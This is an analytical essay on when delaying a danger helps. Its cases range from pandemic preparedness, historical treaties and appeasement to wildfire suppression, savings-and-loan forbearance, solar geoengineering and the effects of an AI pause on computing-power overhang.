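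The 100-day target is still out of reach in many areas, according to the mission's fifth progress report, published in January and summarised in the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026). Research spending kept falling through the 2024 financial year, most sharply for treatments, and many projects were still at an early stage. Countries adopted a WHO pandemic agreement in 2025, and vaccine technology had improved, but large cuts to health and research budgets that year disrupted the work. The secretariat that monitors progress is due to close in 2027, and the report calls for a permanent replacement.

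### Delay, detect, defend

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that even a 100-day vaccine could be too slow against a deliberate attack. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he expected that within a decade tens of thousands of people would have access to the information needed to start a pandemic. Someone could release several viruses at once. He pointed out in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that Omicron infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of scientists first sequencing it. A virus that started in many places at once would spread even faster.

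He therefore wants protection that works against any virus and is in place before an outbreak. Building it will take years, so he proposes delaying access to the most dangerous knowledge and materials in the meantime. Unlike closing a border, which postpones infections, this would postpone people's ability to cause a pandemic.

His main proposal for delay is a treaty banning experiments to find out which viruses could cause a pandemic. In 2022, he thought that nobody had yet credibly identified a virus likely to cause a new pandemic. Once someone publishes such a finding, nobody can withdraw it. He also wants laboratories to carry liability insurance against catastrophic accidents or misuse. Finally, he wants every company that makes custom DNA to screen its customers and their orders, and he estimated that universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold.

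He recommends detecting outbreaks by sequencing all the genetic material in samples rather than testing for known viruses. This should reveal any threat spreading exponentially, including one nobody has seen before. He also wants comfortable, reliable respirators for all essential workers, so that food, water, power and healthcare continue during an outbreak. Finally, he proposes overhead lights with a short ultraviolet wavelength that kills germs but appears harmless to people. He estimates they could remove more than 90 percent of germs from air and surfaces within seconds.

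Progress since 2022 has been uneven. A 2024 US policy required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, a presidential order called for a replacement within 90 days, but officials missed the deadline. Screening has to be nearly universal, because a customer refused by one supplier can try another. Detection has a more established programme. SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, sequences wastewater to look for new threats through SecureBio Detection, formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory. Companies sell germ-killing lamps of the kind he recommends, but few public buildings have them, and respirators for all essential workers remain mostly a plan. A country that detected a new virus early today would still have to rely largely on the measures used in 2020.

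### When restrictions slow vaccine research

The main objection to restricting biological research is that it can slow work on protection. The same knowledge of a virus can help someone misuse it or design a vaccine against it. David Reddy, head of an international association of drug companies, says in the secretariat's announcement that a 100-day response requires scientists to have rapid and open access to pathogens. COVID-19 vaccines drew on decades of earlier research into HIV, Ebola and cancer.

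Esvelt replies that his treaty would not slow beneficial research. He compares it to nuclear security, which did not prevent the use of nuclear power, and to the 1970s pause in recombinant-DNA research. The second comparison is weaker than he suggests, because LeRoy Walters estimated that the episode delayed research by up to two or three years.

The objection is strongest against rules that restrict access to a virus that is already spreading. Vaccine developers need its genome immediately, and an attacker gains little from it because the outbreak has already begun. Esvelt's treaty targets experiments on viruses that aren't yet causing an outbreak, and publishing those results may help attackers more. Supporters of such experiments reply that knowing which viruses are dangerous lets developers prepare vaccines in advance. That benefit is limited if, as Esvelt expects, nobody could distribute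 the vaccines fast enough after an attack, but it could be considerable in a natural outbreak that starts in one place.

Screening DNA orders is easier to defend because it mainly adds checks and leaves legitimate research open. But slow checks during an outbreak would delay vaccine developers. Regulators could reduce the delay by approving laboratories in advance and giving them priority in an emergency. Under the earlier model of the unprotected period, a rule that adds ten days to vaccine development must postpone the danger by ten days to break even.

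## Time for institutions and political change

Laws, inspectorates and treaties also take time to establish, usually years or decades. If a danger arrives later, more of them may be in place. A hostile or careless government may also lose power or change its policy during the delay.

### How long agreements take

The United States dropped the first atomic bombs in August 1945. Almost 23 years later, in July 1968, countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. An American plan for international control of atomic energy had failed in the 1940s. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear plants, opened in 1957, and the UN General Assembly called for a treaty in 1961. By 1968 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China also had the bomb.

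In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, 13 years later, in September 1987. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) recalls the obstacles he faced as chief US negotiator. European governments resisted, relying largely on data from the companies that made the gases, and thirty years of measurements had shown no clear loss of ozone over the middle latitudes.

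Governments spent most of those 13 years deciding whether they needed limits at all. Formal talks began in December 1986 and took only nine months, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024).

Two successful treaties are weak evidence, and an estimate that included the treaties governments never managed to sign would be longer. Still, the two cases give a sense of scale. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, 13 years would end in 2035 and 23 years in 2045. The AI Futures Project's proposed delay until 2040 falls between those dates. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos-level models for nine weeks, about 1 percent of the ozone timeline. That was long enough to repair some software, but it would have helped governments complete a treaty only if the treaty was already almost finished.

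The treaty came 13 years after chemists raised the alarm in 1974, too late to prevent the ozone hole. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion without any visible effect. Once it passed 2 parts per billion, the ozone there began to collapse every spring, and the collapse worsened from about 1979. Delaying a danger doesn't help institutions if it delays the warning equally. Slower growth in CFC use would have given the negotiators more time, provided the chemists had still raised the alarm in 1974.

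### Elapsed time or a shock

Perhaps time alone did little to prepare institutions, and governments acted only when something frightened them. If so, delaying a technology may also delay the events that would prompt governments to act, and institutions would be no better prepared when the danger came.

Accounts differ on whether the ozone hole was the shock that prompted governments to act. British scientists reported it in May 1985, and EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* describes leaders and scientists acting quickly afterwards. Benedick recalls that most scientists thought the hole was an anomaly during the negotiations, because it didn't fit their models and might have had natural causes. Firm evidence against CFCs came only in March 1988, six months after the treaty was signed. He therefore regards the treaty as a rare case of governments paying to prevent a harm that nobody had yet proved.

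Benedick has some interest in this version, since it makes the negotiators look far-sighted, and the ozone hole could have alarmed politicians even while scientists were unsure of its cause. But in both accounts, the preparation came first. EARTH Magazine notes that 28 countries had agreed in the Vienna Convention to share information on CFCs two months before the news of the hole. The convention also let the UN's environment agency start negotiations on limits. The later proof had a large effect partly because the Montreal Protocol was designed to be revised. Expert panels reviewed the evidence regularly, and governments extended the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90.

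The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had a similar effect on nuclear diplomacy. Within ten months, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line between their capitals and joined Britain in banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. They had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. They had done much less work on the NPT, which took almost five more years, and China's first nuclear test in 1964 gave them another reason to hurry.

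In both cases, the shock sped up work already under way. A delay is useful if diplomats and officials spend it drafting rules and training inspectors, so that governments have something to adopt when an alarming event changes their minds. Simply waiting for such an event is much riskier, because with some technologies the first shock could be the catastrophe.

### Waiting for a better government

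Governments can get worse as well as better. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the US government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Suppose careless governments give way to careful ones at a rate b per year, and careful governments to careless ones at a rate a. If the government is careless today, the chance that a careful one is in power after t years is

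b / (a + b) · (1 − e^(−(a + b)t)).

Suppose that careful and careless governments replace each other at a rate of 10 percent a year in each direction, and that a launch carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe under a careful government and a 30 percent risk under a careless one. If a careless government is in power, a five-year delay lowers the expected risk from 30 to about 24 percent. If a careful government is in power, the same delay raises it from 10 to about 16 percent. The prospect of political change therefore favors delay only when the present government is worse than the likely average of its successors. Laws and treaties can make a good period last longer because they are harder to revoke than a president's order.

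### Containment

The best-known policy of waiting for another government to change is containment, the American strategy towards the Soviet Union after the Second World War. In *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, published under the pseudonym X, the diplomat George Kennan (1947) argued that the United States should firmly block Soviet expansion and wait. He expected the strain to promote "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power".

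Kennan had several reasons to think that time favoured the West. The Soviet Union had built up heavy industry while neglecting farming, housing and roads, and its people were exhausted. It had no reliable way to transfer power. Stalin had needed 12 years to secure his position after Lenin, and millions of people had died in the process. Most party members had joined since the last party congress and had no contact with the small group at the top. Kennan also thought that the Soviet leaders could be patient, because they believed from their theory that capitalism would fall eventually, so they had no deadline that would push them into a desperate war.

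In his 1947 article, Kennan asked what would happen if the West held out for ten to fifteen years. Stalin died six years later and his successors were less brutal, but the Soviet Union lasted until 1991, 44 years after the article. For most of that time, waiting carried a state risk. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and over the next 42 years, a 1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war would have added up to about one in three, and a 0.1 percent yearly chance to about 4 percent. Nobody knows the true rate, so we can't conclude from the good outcome that the wait was safe.

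Containment may have been the best choice available, since the main alternatives were war or large concessions. How much it contributed to the Soviet collapse is uncertain, and Kennan wrote that American behaviour alone could not decide the fate of communism. The nuclear arsenals shrank a great deal after 1991, but Russia still has thousands of warheads under a government that is again hostile to the West.

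### Britain and Germany after Munich

In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, agreed at Munich that Hitler could take the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia. Germany seized the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939, and Britain declared war on Germany that September.

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British concessions to Hitler were mainly meant to gain time. British leaders expected war eventually, and they believed that the military balance had moved in Germany's favour by 1936 but that rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade. Ferguson (2006), in *The Pity of Peace*, mentions British military planners who in 1936 recommended an understanding with Germany to gain time, but he thinks the policy was a disaster and that anyone who defends it has to show that Britain was better off fighting a year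 later.

Both sides became much stronger in the meantime. Air Marshal Robert Saundby, a wartime deputy head of Britain's bomber force, described Britain's gains in N.Z.P.A.'s *Britain's 1939 Defences*. Williamson Murray (2014), a military historian and critic of the Munich agreement, described Germany's in an article for a journal about Churchill.

| | Autumn 1938 | May 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| British fighters | Two or three squadrons of Hurricanes, at most six Spitfires | Modern aircraft in every fighter squadron |
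| British radar | No working station, by Saundby's account | A chain of twenty stations |
| German armoured divisions | Three, with light tanks | Ten, three of them with Czech tanks |
| Czech army and arms factories | Available to fight Germany | In German hands |

The fighters and radar that Britain gained from the delay won the Battle of Britain in the summer of 1940, but Britain needed them so badly because Germany had by then conquered France and could attack from airfields close to the Channel. In 1938, according to Murray, German bombers would have had to fly from Germany and could have done little damage. He doubts that three divisions of light tanks could have defeated France, since ten only just broke through in 1940. Germany was also short of oil, rubber and foreign currency, and didn't yet have the 1939 pact with Stalin that softened the effect of a British blockade.

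The table also overstates the benefit of the delay. Eight of the twenty months between Munich and May 1940 came after war had broken out, so Britain would have made some of its gains in an earlier war too.

Chamberlain's motive affected how Britain used the time. Grimwood (1996), in *Aftermath of Munich*, concludes that Chamberlain's main aim was to prevent the war, not to postpone it. Bouverie (2019), in *Did Appeasement Allow the British Breathing Space to Rearm?*, says that ministers urged him to speed up rearmament after Munich and that he refused because he believed he had brought back peace. Murray calls the next six months wasted. The government extended its fighter contracts from two years to three but didn't order faster production. Grimwood is less severe, noting that Chamberlain did see the need for more fighters and anti-aircraft guns, and that British aircraft production matched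 Germany's by September 1939.

On balance, the delay probably hurt Britain and France. It improved Britain's air defences but weakened the Allies on land, where the Germans won in 1940. A longer delay might have worked out differently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Munich*, Hitler told his commanders in November 1937 that Germany's lead in rearmament would shrink and that it had to strike by 1943–45 at the latest. Like the British planners, he thought time would eventually favour Britain, so he didn't wait long to go to war.

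The general condition is easy to write down. Suppose the delaying side's strength grows by g a year and its adversary's by h, and that the delaying side gives up p in order to get the delay. A delay of D years improves its relative position only if

(g − h) · D > p.

At Munich, p included the Czech army, and Germany acquired much of its equipment. Even if Britain was gaining on Germany every year, it needed enough years to make up for that loss. The adversary also influences D, and it has a reason to act early if it sees the balance moving against it.

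### The Iran agreement

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran postponed a danger more directly. Iran said that its uranium enrichment was peaceful, but the centrifuges used to make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. In exchange for relief from sanctions, Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted close inspection. The time it would have needed to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year, and building a working weapon would have taken longer.

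Many of the limits were due to expire after ten to fifteen years, the same span Kennan had considered. Critics feared that Iran would then be richer and free to build a much larger enrichment industry, so g would be smaller than h. Supporters replied that some inspections would continue permanently and that a decade might bring a different government or at least better relations.

Nobody found out who was right, because political change in the United States led it to leave the agreement. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019. A senior Pentagon official told Congress that by February 2023 Iran could have made enough material for a bomb in about 12 days. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

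The Iran nuclear agreement kept the country further from a bomb for several years, and foreign governments would have had more warning of an attempt to build one. But its designers counted on political continuity at home for at least a decade. A delay that depends on an agreement can end when the government changes on either side, including the side that wanted the delay.

### What AI regulators did with the time

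The European Union's AI Act is the clearest test so far of whether governments use time to build institutions for AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. Since 2 August 2025, companies that provide the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, but the Commission couldn't enforce this for the first year. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission reports that its AI Office spent that year collecting information from companies, discussing their safety practices with them and building up the staff and procedures it would need.

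The powers took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that a panel of 60 independent experts had recently met for the first time. The powers took effect more than five years after the proposal, but officials made good use of the year before enforcement in this part of the law.

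Preparations went much worse for the rules on "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. These rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to systems built into products a year later. They were postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the postponement took effect on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

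Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that EU countries were late in naming national authorities and that technical standards were also late. The deadline for naming authorities was August 2025. Forkast reported that only nine of the 27 countries had fully done so by June 2026. Without these authorities, nobody can approve the independent bodies that check high-risk products, an industry representative told Euronews (*European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025).

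This postponement lengthens the period in which the technology advances without the protection. It matters less for catastrophes than it may seem, because the rules for the most advanced models cover most of those risks and are already in force. But it shows that a deadline years away doesn't make governments prepare. The same amendment also bans AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, starting in December 2026, less than five months after publication. A narrow ban needs far less administration than a system for checking thousands of products, so governments can more realistically set one up during a short delay.

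Progress between countries has been slower. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024, but it focuses on human rights and democracy and excludes national defence. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a non-binding declaration. No treaty yet limits how capable countries or companies may make their AI systems.

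AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that governments shouldn't expect to repeat the NPT with AI. Nuclear inspectors can monitor enriched uranium and plutonium, which are scarce, whereas people can copy AI models and smuggle chips. The article accepts that export controls can gain time but says governments must then decide how to use it. It recommends agreements on standards, like those for civil aviation. These are easier to reach, but they work better for a technology that countries want to use safely than for one that some countries want to stop.

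### Temporary controls that become permanent

Some people oppose even a temporary pause because they doubt that it would end. Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a short moratorium might become a "de facto permaban" if officials kept extending it. He thinks competition would probably prevent this in most cases, and he worries more about a single dominant country or an international body with wide discretion over the launch date. Enforcing the pause could also require a strong system of control, which might push the world towards totalitarian government.

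How much this worry should count depends on how bad a permanent ban would be. Suppose a pause cuts the risk of a launch from 20 to 10 percent but has a probability q of becoming permanent. Let v be the value of a world that never launches, as a share of the value of a successful launch. Ignoring the other costs of waiting, the pause is better than launching now if

(1 − q) · 0.9 + q · v > 0.8.

If a world without the technology is worth almost nothing by comparison, the pause is worthwhile only when q is below about 11 percent. If that world is worth half as much, q can be as high as 25 percent. If it is worth more than 80 percent as much, even a permanent ban is better than launching now.

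The form of the pause affects q. A leading developer that pauses alone is unlikely to bring about a permanent ban, because the pause loses its purpose when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom expects it to be harder to lift if it results from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. A strictly enforced worldwide ban has the greatest risk of becoming permanent, since development couldn't continue anywhere.

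The usual way to keep temporary controls from becoming permanent is to set an end date. Some temporary controls do end, as the recombinant-DNA pause did after seven months and New Zealand's border closure did after two years. In 1995, by contrast, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, having agreed at the start to decide after 25 years whether to continue it. Few people regard that as a mistake, since the danger hadn't gone away. An end date should therefore require a new decision, with renewal possible if the evidence supports it. The weakness is that the same officials may control both the evidence and the decision.

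Limiting the scope of a pause also reduces the need for surveillance. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. This would require access to a few buildings rather than monitoring the general public. Such inspections work only while dangerous models need centres that large, so each renewal of the pause could require more intrusive checks than the last.

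## When the danger grows during the wait

A catastrophe may do more damage if it is postponed. If the damage grows faster than the discount rate, a delay makes matters worse unless it also makes the catastrophe less likely.

### The growth formula

Suppose a loss grows at a rate g per year while people put it off, and they discount later losses at a rate r. A delay of D years then multiplies the present value of the loss by

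e^((g − r)D).

If the loss grows at 5 percent a year (g) and the discount rate is 2 percent (r), a ten-year delay raises the discounted loss by 35 percent. The loss grows by 65 percent, and discounting takes 18 percent off the larger amount. At a discount rate of zero, any growth in the loss counts against waiting.

The formula treats the catastrophe as certain. A delay can still be worthwhile if it makes catastrophe less likely, but in this example the ten-year delay would have to lower the chance by at least 26 percent, for instance from 20 percent to below 15 percent.

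A danger can grow during a wait because fuel accumulates, as dead wood does in a forest where people put out every fire. It can also grow because a measure masks the symptoms while the cause gets worse. People may also lose practice at handling the danger because they no longer face smaller versions of it.

### Putting out small fires

Firefighters who put out a small fire leave behind the wood and brush it would have burned. The next fire has more fuel and is harder to stop, which foresters call the fire suppression paradox. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) examines a second effect that occurs even without a build-up of fuel. Crews can easily put out weak fires but can't stop the most intense ones, so the fires that escape them are mostly severe.

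The researchers used a simulation because firefighting is so common that they had almost no untouched forests for comparison. They simulated each fire under five policies, from no firefighting to the greatest effort crews could realistically make, in many weather conditions. They repeated this for 25 levels of dryness and 25 levels of fuel, for a total of 10 million fires.

In the simulation, the share of a fire's area that burned severely was more than twice as high with the greatest firefighting effort as with none. Average severity rose by as much as a century of climate change would have raised it. The largest 1 percent of fires accounted for 91 percent of the area burned, compared with 4 percent without firefighting. The actual figure for the United States is 98 percent, so the simulation is realistic at least in this respect.

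The burned area also grew faster as conditions got worse:

| Firefighting | Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | Years for burned area to double as fuel builds up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 94 |
| Greatest effort | 14 | 19 |
| Mainly against intense fires | 44 | 133 |

Firefighting still reduces the total area that burns. The burned area doubles sooner partly because it starts so low, as crews put out nearly every fire in mild conditions. The simulation also leaves out the paradox itself, because in it, earlier firefighting doesn't affect how much fuel is available to later fires. Kreider and colleagues think this makes their estimate conservative. Their study is therefore good evidence that firefighting leaves the worst fires burning, but it doesn't measure how much worse a particular forest burns because someone put out an earlier fire.

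Letting mild fires burn and deliberately lighting fires in safe weather are partial remedies. In most conditions, a policy aimed mainly at intense fires reduced the severely burned share by about 15 percent compared with no firefighting. But allowing or setting fires isn't always safe near houses, and it means more frequent smoke. And when crews put out all the mild fires, most people experience only extreme ones, which makes them less likely to support letting any fire burn.

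### Keeping insolvent lenders open

Financial regulators sometimes let a failing bank stay open in the hope that it will recover, a practice called forbearance. The best-measured case is that of American savings-and-loan associations, or "thrifts", in the 1980s. Thrifts used short-term deposits to make long-term mortgage loans at fixed rates. Between January 1980 and May 1981, the interest rate on three-month government debt rose from 6.5 to 16.3 percent. Thrifts had to pay depositors far more while their old mortgages earned the same, and many came to owe more than their assets were worth.

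*The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson, 1993) describes how regulators kept troubled thrifts open. They lowered the capital that thrifts had to hold from 5 to 3 percent of assets and changed the accounting rules in ways that hid losses. They hoped that falling interest rates would make the thrifts healthy again. Rates did fall after 1982, but most of the troubled thrifts failed anyway.

In 1991 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the delay had added $66 billion, in 1990 dollars, to the cost of dealing with insolvent thrifts. *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter to the editor in American Banker, explains the calculation. The CBO looked at 1,130 thrifts that the government had closed or sold since 1980, or expected to by the end of 1991. They had been insolvent for 38 months on average, and dealing with them cost $127 billion. Using a model based on the market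 value of each thrift's assets and debts, the CBO estimated that prompt action would have cost $61 billion. A loss that doubles in 38 months grows by about 24 percent a year.

At that rate, the delay would have saved money only if thrifts responsible for about half of the eventual losses had recovered. Around 345 once-insolvent thrifts were still open and solvent on paper in 1991, but the CBO expected 70 percent of them to fail too. Allowing for the survivors reduced the estimated cost of the delay by only $1.5 billion.

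The losses grew so fast because insolvency gave owners a reason to gamble. If regulators close a thrift with assets worth $90 million and deposits of $100 million, the owners get nothing and the government's deposit insurance fund loses $10 million. If the thrift stays open, the owners can back a project that gains $20 million one time in five and otherwise loses $20 million. On average the project loses $12 million, but the owners keep $10 million if it succeeds and are no worse off if it fails. The insurance fund's expected loss rises from $10 million to $24 million. Depositors have little reason to object, because the government guarantees their money.

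Thrifts behaved much as this example predicts. Those that failed later in the decade had more than doubled their assets between 1982 and 1985. By 1987, bad investments, especially in south-western real estate, explained nearly all of the industry's remaining problems. Fraud accounted for only about a tenth of the cost, according to Thomson. The regulators had correctly guessed that the original danger would pass, but a new one had developed while they waited.

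The damage also spread to healthy lenders. Insolvent thrifts offered high interest to attract deposits, so in 1987 solvent thrifts in Texas had to pay half a percentage point more than thrifts elsewhere. Hundtofte (2017), in *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?*, compared states with more and less forbearance. To separate the effect of forbearance from local economic conditions, he relied on a difference between states that dated from the nineteenth century, when some had begun to allow another kind of thrift. A better-funded agency insured these thrifts and was quicker to close them. States with more forbearance had a property boom in the 1980s, then a larger bust in which economic output fell by a cumulative total of more than 3 percent.

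Studies disagree about how expensive the delay was. Thomson, who co-wrote one that found a large cost, cites another by George Benston and Mike Carhill that found forbearance not particularly costly. Regulators had few alternatives at first. In 1980 the thrifts' insurance fund had $6 billion and 34 employees, while closing all the insolvent thrifts would have cost at least $25 billion. The shortage helps explain why regulators waited, but it does less to justify the wait, because Congress could have supplied the money earlier. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess?* finds that between 1985 and 1989 the cost of delay rose on average but not in every year, so a regulator who looked only at a year without an increase could easily have concluded that waiting was working.

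### Solar geoengineering

Some climate researchers have suggested using solar geoengineering to gain time. It would mask warming by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most likely with fine particles that aircraft release into the upper atmosphere. Countries need decades to replace fossil fuels, and warming will do serious harm in the meantime. The particles could hold temperatures down during those decades, and people would release fewer of them as emissions fell and greenhouse gases declined. Supporters say this should accompany emissions cuts, not replace them.

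The particles stay up for only about a year, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, so someone has to keep replacing the particles. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* concludes that if the releases stopped, the climate would reach nearly the state it would have been in without them within one to two decades. The University of Exeter's account of the report puts the possible warming at 1 to 2°C. People and ecosystems would have far less time to adapt than if the same warming had come gradually.

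Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, cite climate models in which about half of the eventual warming comes within ten years of such a change. They also suggest a safe speed for a gradual exit, 0.2°C per decade, which is the fastest warming in an optimistic emissions scenario. Suppose greenhouse gases would warm the planet by 0.2°C per decade and the particles cancel all of it:

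| Years of masking | Hidden warming | Warming within ten years of a sudden stop | Length of a gradual exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4°C | 0.2°C | 20 years |
| 50 | 1.0°C | 0.5°C | 50 years |
| 100 | 2.0°C | 1.0°C | 100 years |

Phasing out the masking safely therefore takes as long as the masking lasted, assuming greenhouse gases add no further warming during the phase-out. If they do, the phase-out takes longer and a sudden stop is worse than the table shows.

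Parker and Irvine think people have exaggerated the danger of a sudden stop. It would cause a shock only if the particles were offsetting a lot of warming and nobody restarted the releases for a long time. The risk is small if the particles offset less than roughly 0.4°C. A month after an interruption, 92 percent of the particles would remain, and half would take more than eight months to disappear. Operators would therefore have at least a few months to repair the system or use backup aircraft. Even a very large programme would cost at most about $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run, so several countries could take over if one stopped. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* gives a longer limit of a year or two for restarting.

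This is a convincing reply to fears of a terrorist attack or a technical failure. It is less convincing about politics. The Royal Society warns that even temporary masking could last more than a century, and at least one capable government would have to remain willing to continue it throughout. The buying-time argument also works only if governments cut emissions faster while the particles make warming less noticeable, yet people propose the particles because governments have been too slow. If cooler temperatures weaken the pressure to act, the hidden warming grows, and so does the eventual shock. Masking also doesn't stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic.

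### Computing power that builds up during an AI pause

A common objection to pausing AI is that a pause creates an overhang. If governments ban larger training runs for several years while chips and algorithms keep improving, companies can suddenly train much more capable models when the ban ends. One commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* imagined a three-year pause with three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last. A billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much computing power. The commenter took the factor of four from a comparison of two graphics cards, so 64 is probably too high, but a smaller increase would still create an overhang.

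AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says that a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly and progress can largely catch up to where it would have been. Alternatively, progress might resume at its old rate, and a year's pause would then delay everything by a year. The essay concludes that the outcome would probably fall between these two.

Gan's model, in which an AI company has 18 months of development ahead of it, shows how catching up works. Suppose research advances in proportion to computing power, which doubles every six months. At full speed, the 18 months produce 2³ − 1 = 7 units of research. If the company pauses for a year at the beginning while computing power keeps growing, it resumes with four times as much. It then needs s months to finish, where

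4 · (2^(s/6) − 1) = 7.

This gives about 8.8 months instead of 18. The pause would have a larger effect if computing power grew more slowly while it lasted:

| Computing power during the one-year pause | Months needed after the pause | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles twice | 8.8 | 2.8 months |
| Doubles once | 13 | 7 months |
| Doesn't grow | 18 | 12 months |

In the first case, a year's pause delays the most capable AI by less than three months. As explained earlier, getting through the later levels faster can reduce the danger, unless rushing makes each step riskier. The company moves four times as fast as normal right after the pause but only about 1.4 times as fast at the end, so it rushes most through the earlier levels, which are probably safer.

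### Replies to the overhang argument

One reply is that a pause would reduce investment in chips, because companies would have less reason to buy them. How much investment falls depends on what the pause covers. Customers would still pay to use existing models, which need chips to run. Companies that expected the pause to end soon might even stockpile chips. A long pause would probably reduce investment much more than a short one.

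Governments could also limit hardware, which would move the result towards the bottom row of the table. They could count large AI chips and factories fairly easily, but stopping people from thinking of better algorithms would be much harder. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom mentions an extreme case in which a pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware and nobody can control them any more. Any very long pause has to prevent this.

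A pause can also end gradually. Suppose a one-year pause leaves companies with four times the computing power that regulators allow, and that power keeps doubling every six months. If regulators then double the limit every four months, the limit catches up after two years, with time for safety checks at each step. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a long moratorium that governments would lift only once they had justified confidence that advanced AI wouldn't cause a catastrophe. This removes the danger of a fixed end date, though the moratorium would still end suddenly if it collapsed.

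Finally, a jump matters less if safety research has advanced during the pause. If the risk of each step is proportional to speed, a year of safety research would have to cut that risk by three quarters to offset the rush right after the pause, but by only 27 percent at the end. Whether a year is enough depends on the pace of safety research, which has not been measured.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that a leading developer and a follower observe while computing power grows. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, but less than six after 24 months. Even so, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 percent in a race to 6.7 percent with a 24-month pause, or 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause. These figures depend on assumed hazard rates and on both sides complying. In the basic version, the agreement can hold only until a review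 in about month 19. In this model, the overhang makes the pause harder to maintain but doesn't come close to cancelling its benefit.

Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for similar jumps elsewhere and found none. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence, because a good comparison would need a technology whose main input kept getting cheaper while people were banned from using it. Such a case probably doesn't exist, according to *Cruxes for overhang*.

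### Chips, algorithms and practice

The size of an overhang depends on whether progress comes mainly from computing power or from algorithms. If it comes mainly from computing power, unused chips allow a large jump in capability when the pause ends, but controlling chips can prevent that jump. If it comes mainly from algorithms, models can become more capable even during the pause, despite a fixed limit on computing power.

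The evidence suggests that both matter, but it doesn't separate them well. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell tenfold between 2023 and 2025, and cheaper chips, better algorithms and competition between companies could all have contributed. At that pace, the price would fall about thirtyfold in three years. If algorithms contributed half of the improvement in proportional terms, the same performance would need only a fifth or a sixth of the computing power after a three-year pause. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a real pause, though, because researchers often need large training runs to learn which ideas work. Gan's 2026 model assumes rather than measures how much computing power speeds up research, so it can't settle the question.

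A pause may also leave people with less practice. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas only on GPT-4-level or weaker models. Bostrom worries that the world would miss the chance to adapt to weaker systems before meeting much stronger ones. This is a good objection to a pause that stops researchers from studying intermediate models. But people would keep using existing models, and for some safety problems those may be enough to practise on for years.

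### How to recognise a growing danger

The most useful check is to estimate each year how much damage would follow if the delay ended then. Foresters can measure the fuel in a forest, and climate scientists can estimate the hidden warming. For an AI pause, regulators could compare the largest training run companies could do with the largest one allowed. If these numbers rise faster than protection improves, the danger is growing.

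Someone independent should measure whether the danger is growing. The thrifts' regulators had a strong interest in making the losses look small, and their accounting rules let them do so. Outsiders could still have noticed that insolvent thrifts were expanding quickly, which is itself a warning sign. A company increases the danger when it takes bigger risks during a delay because others would bear the losses.

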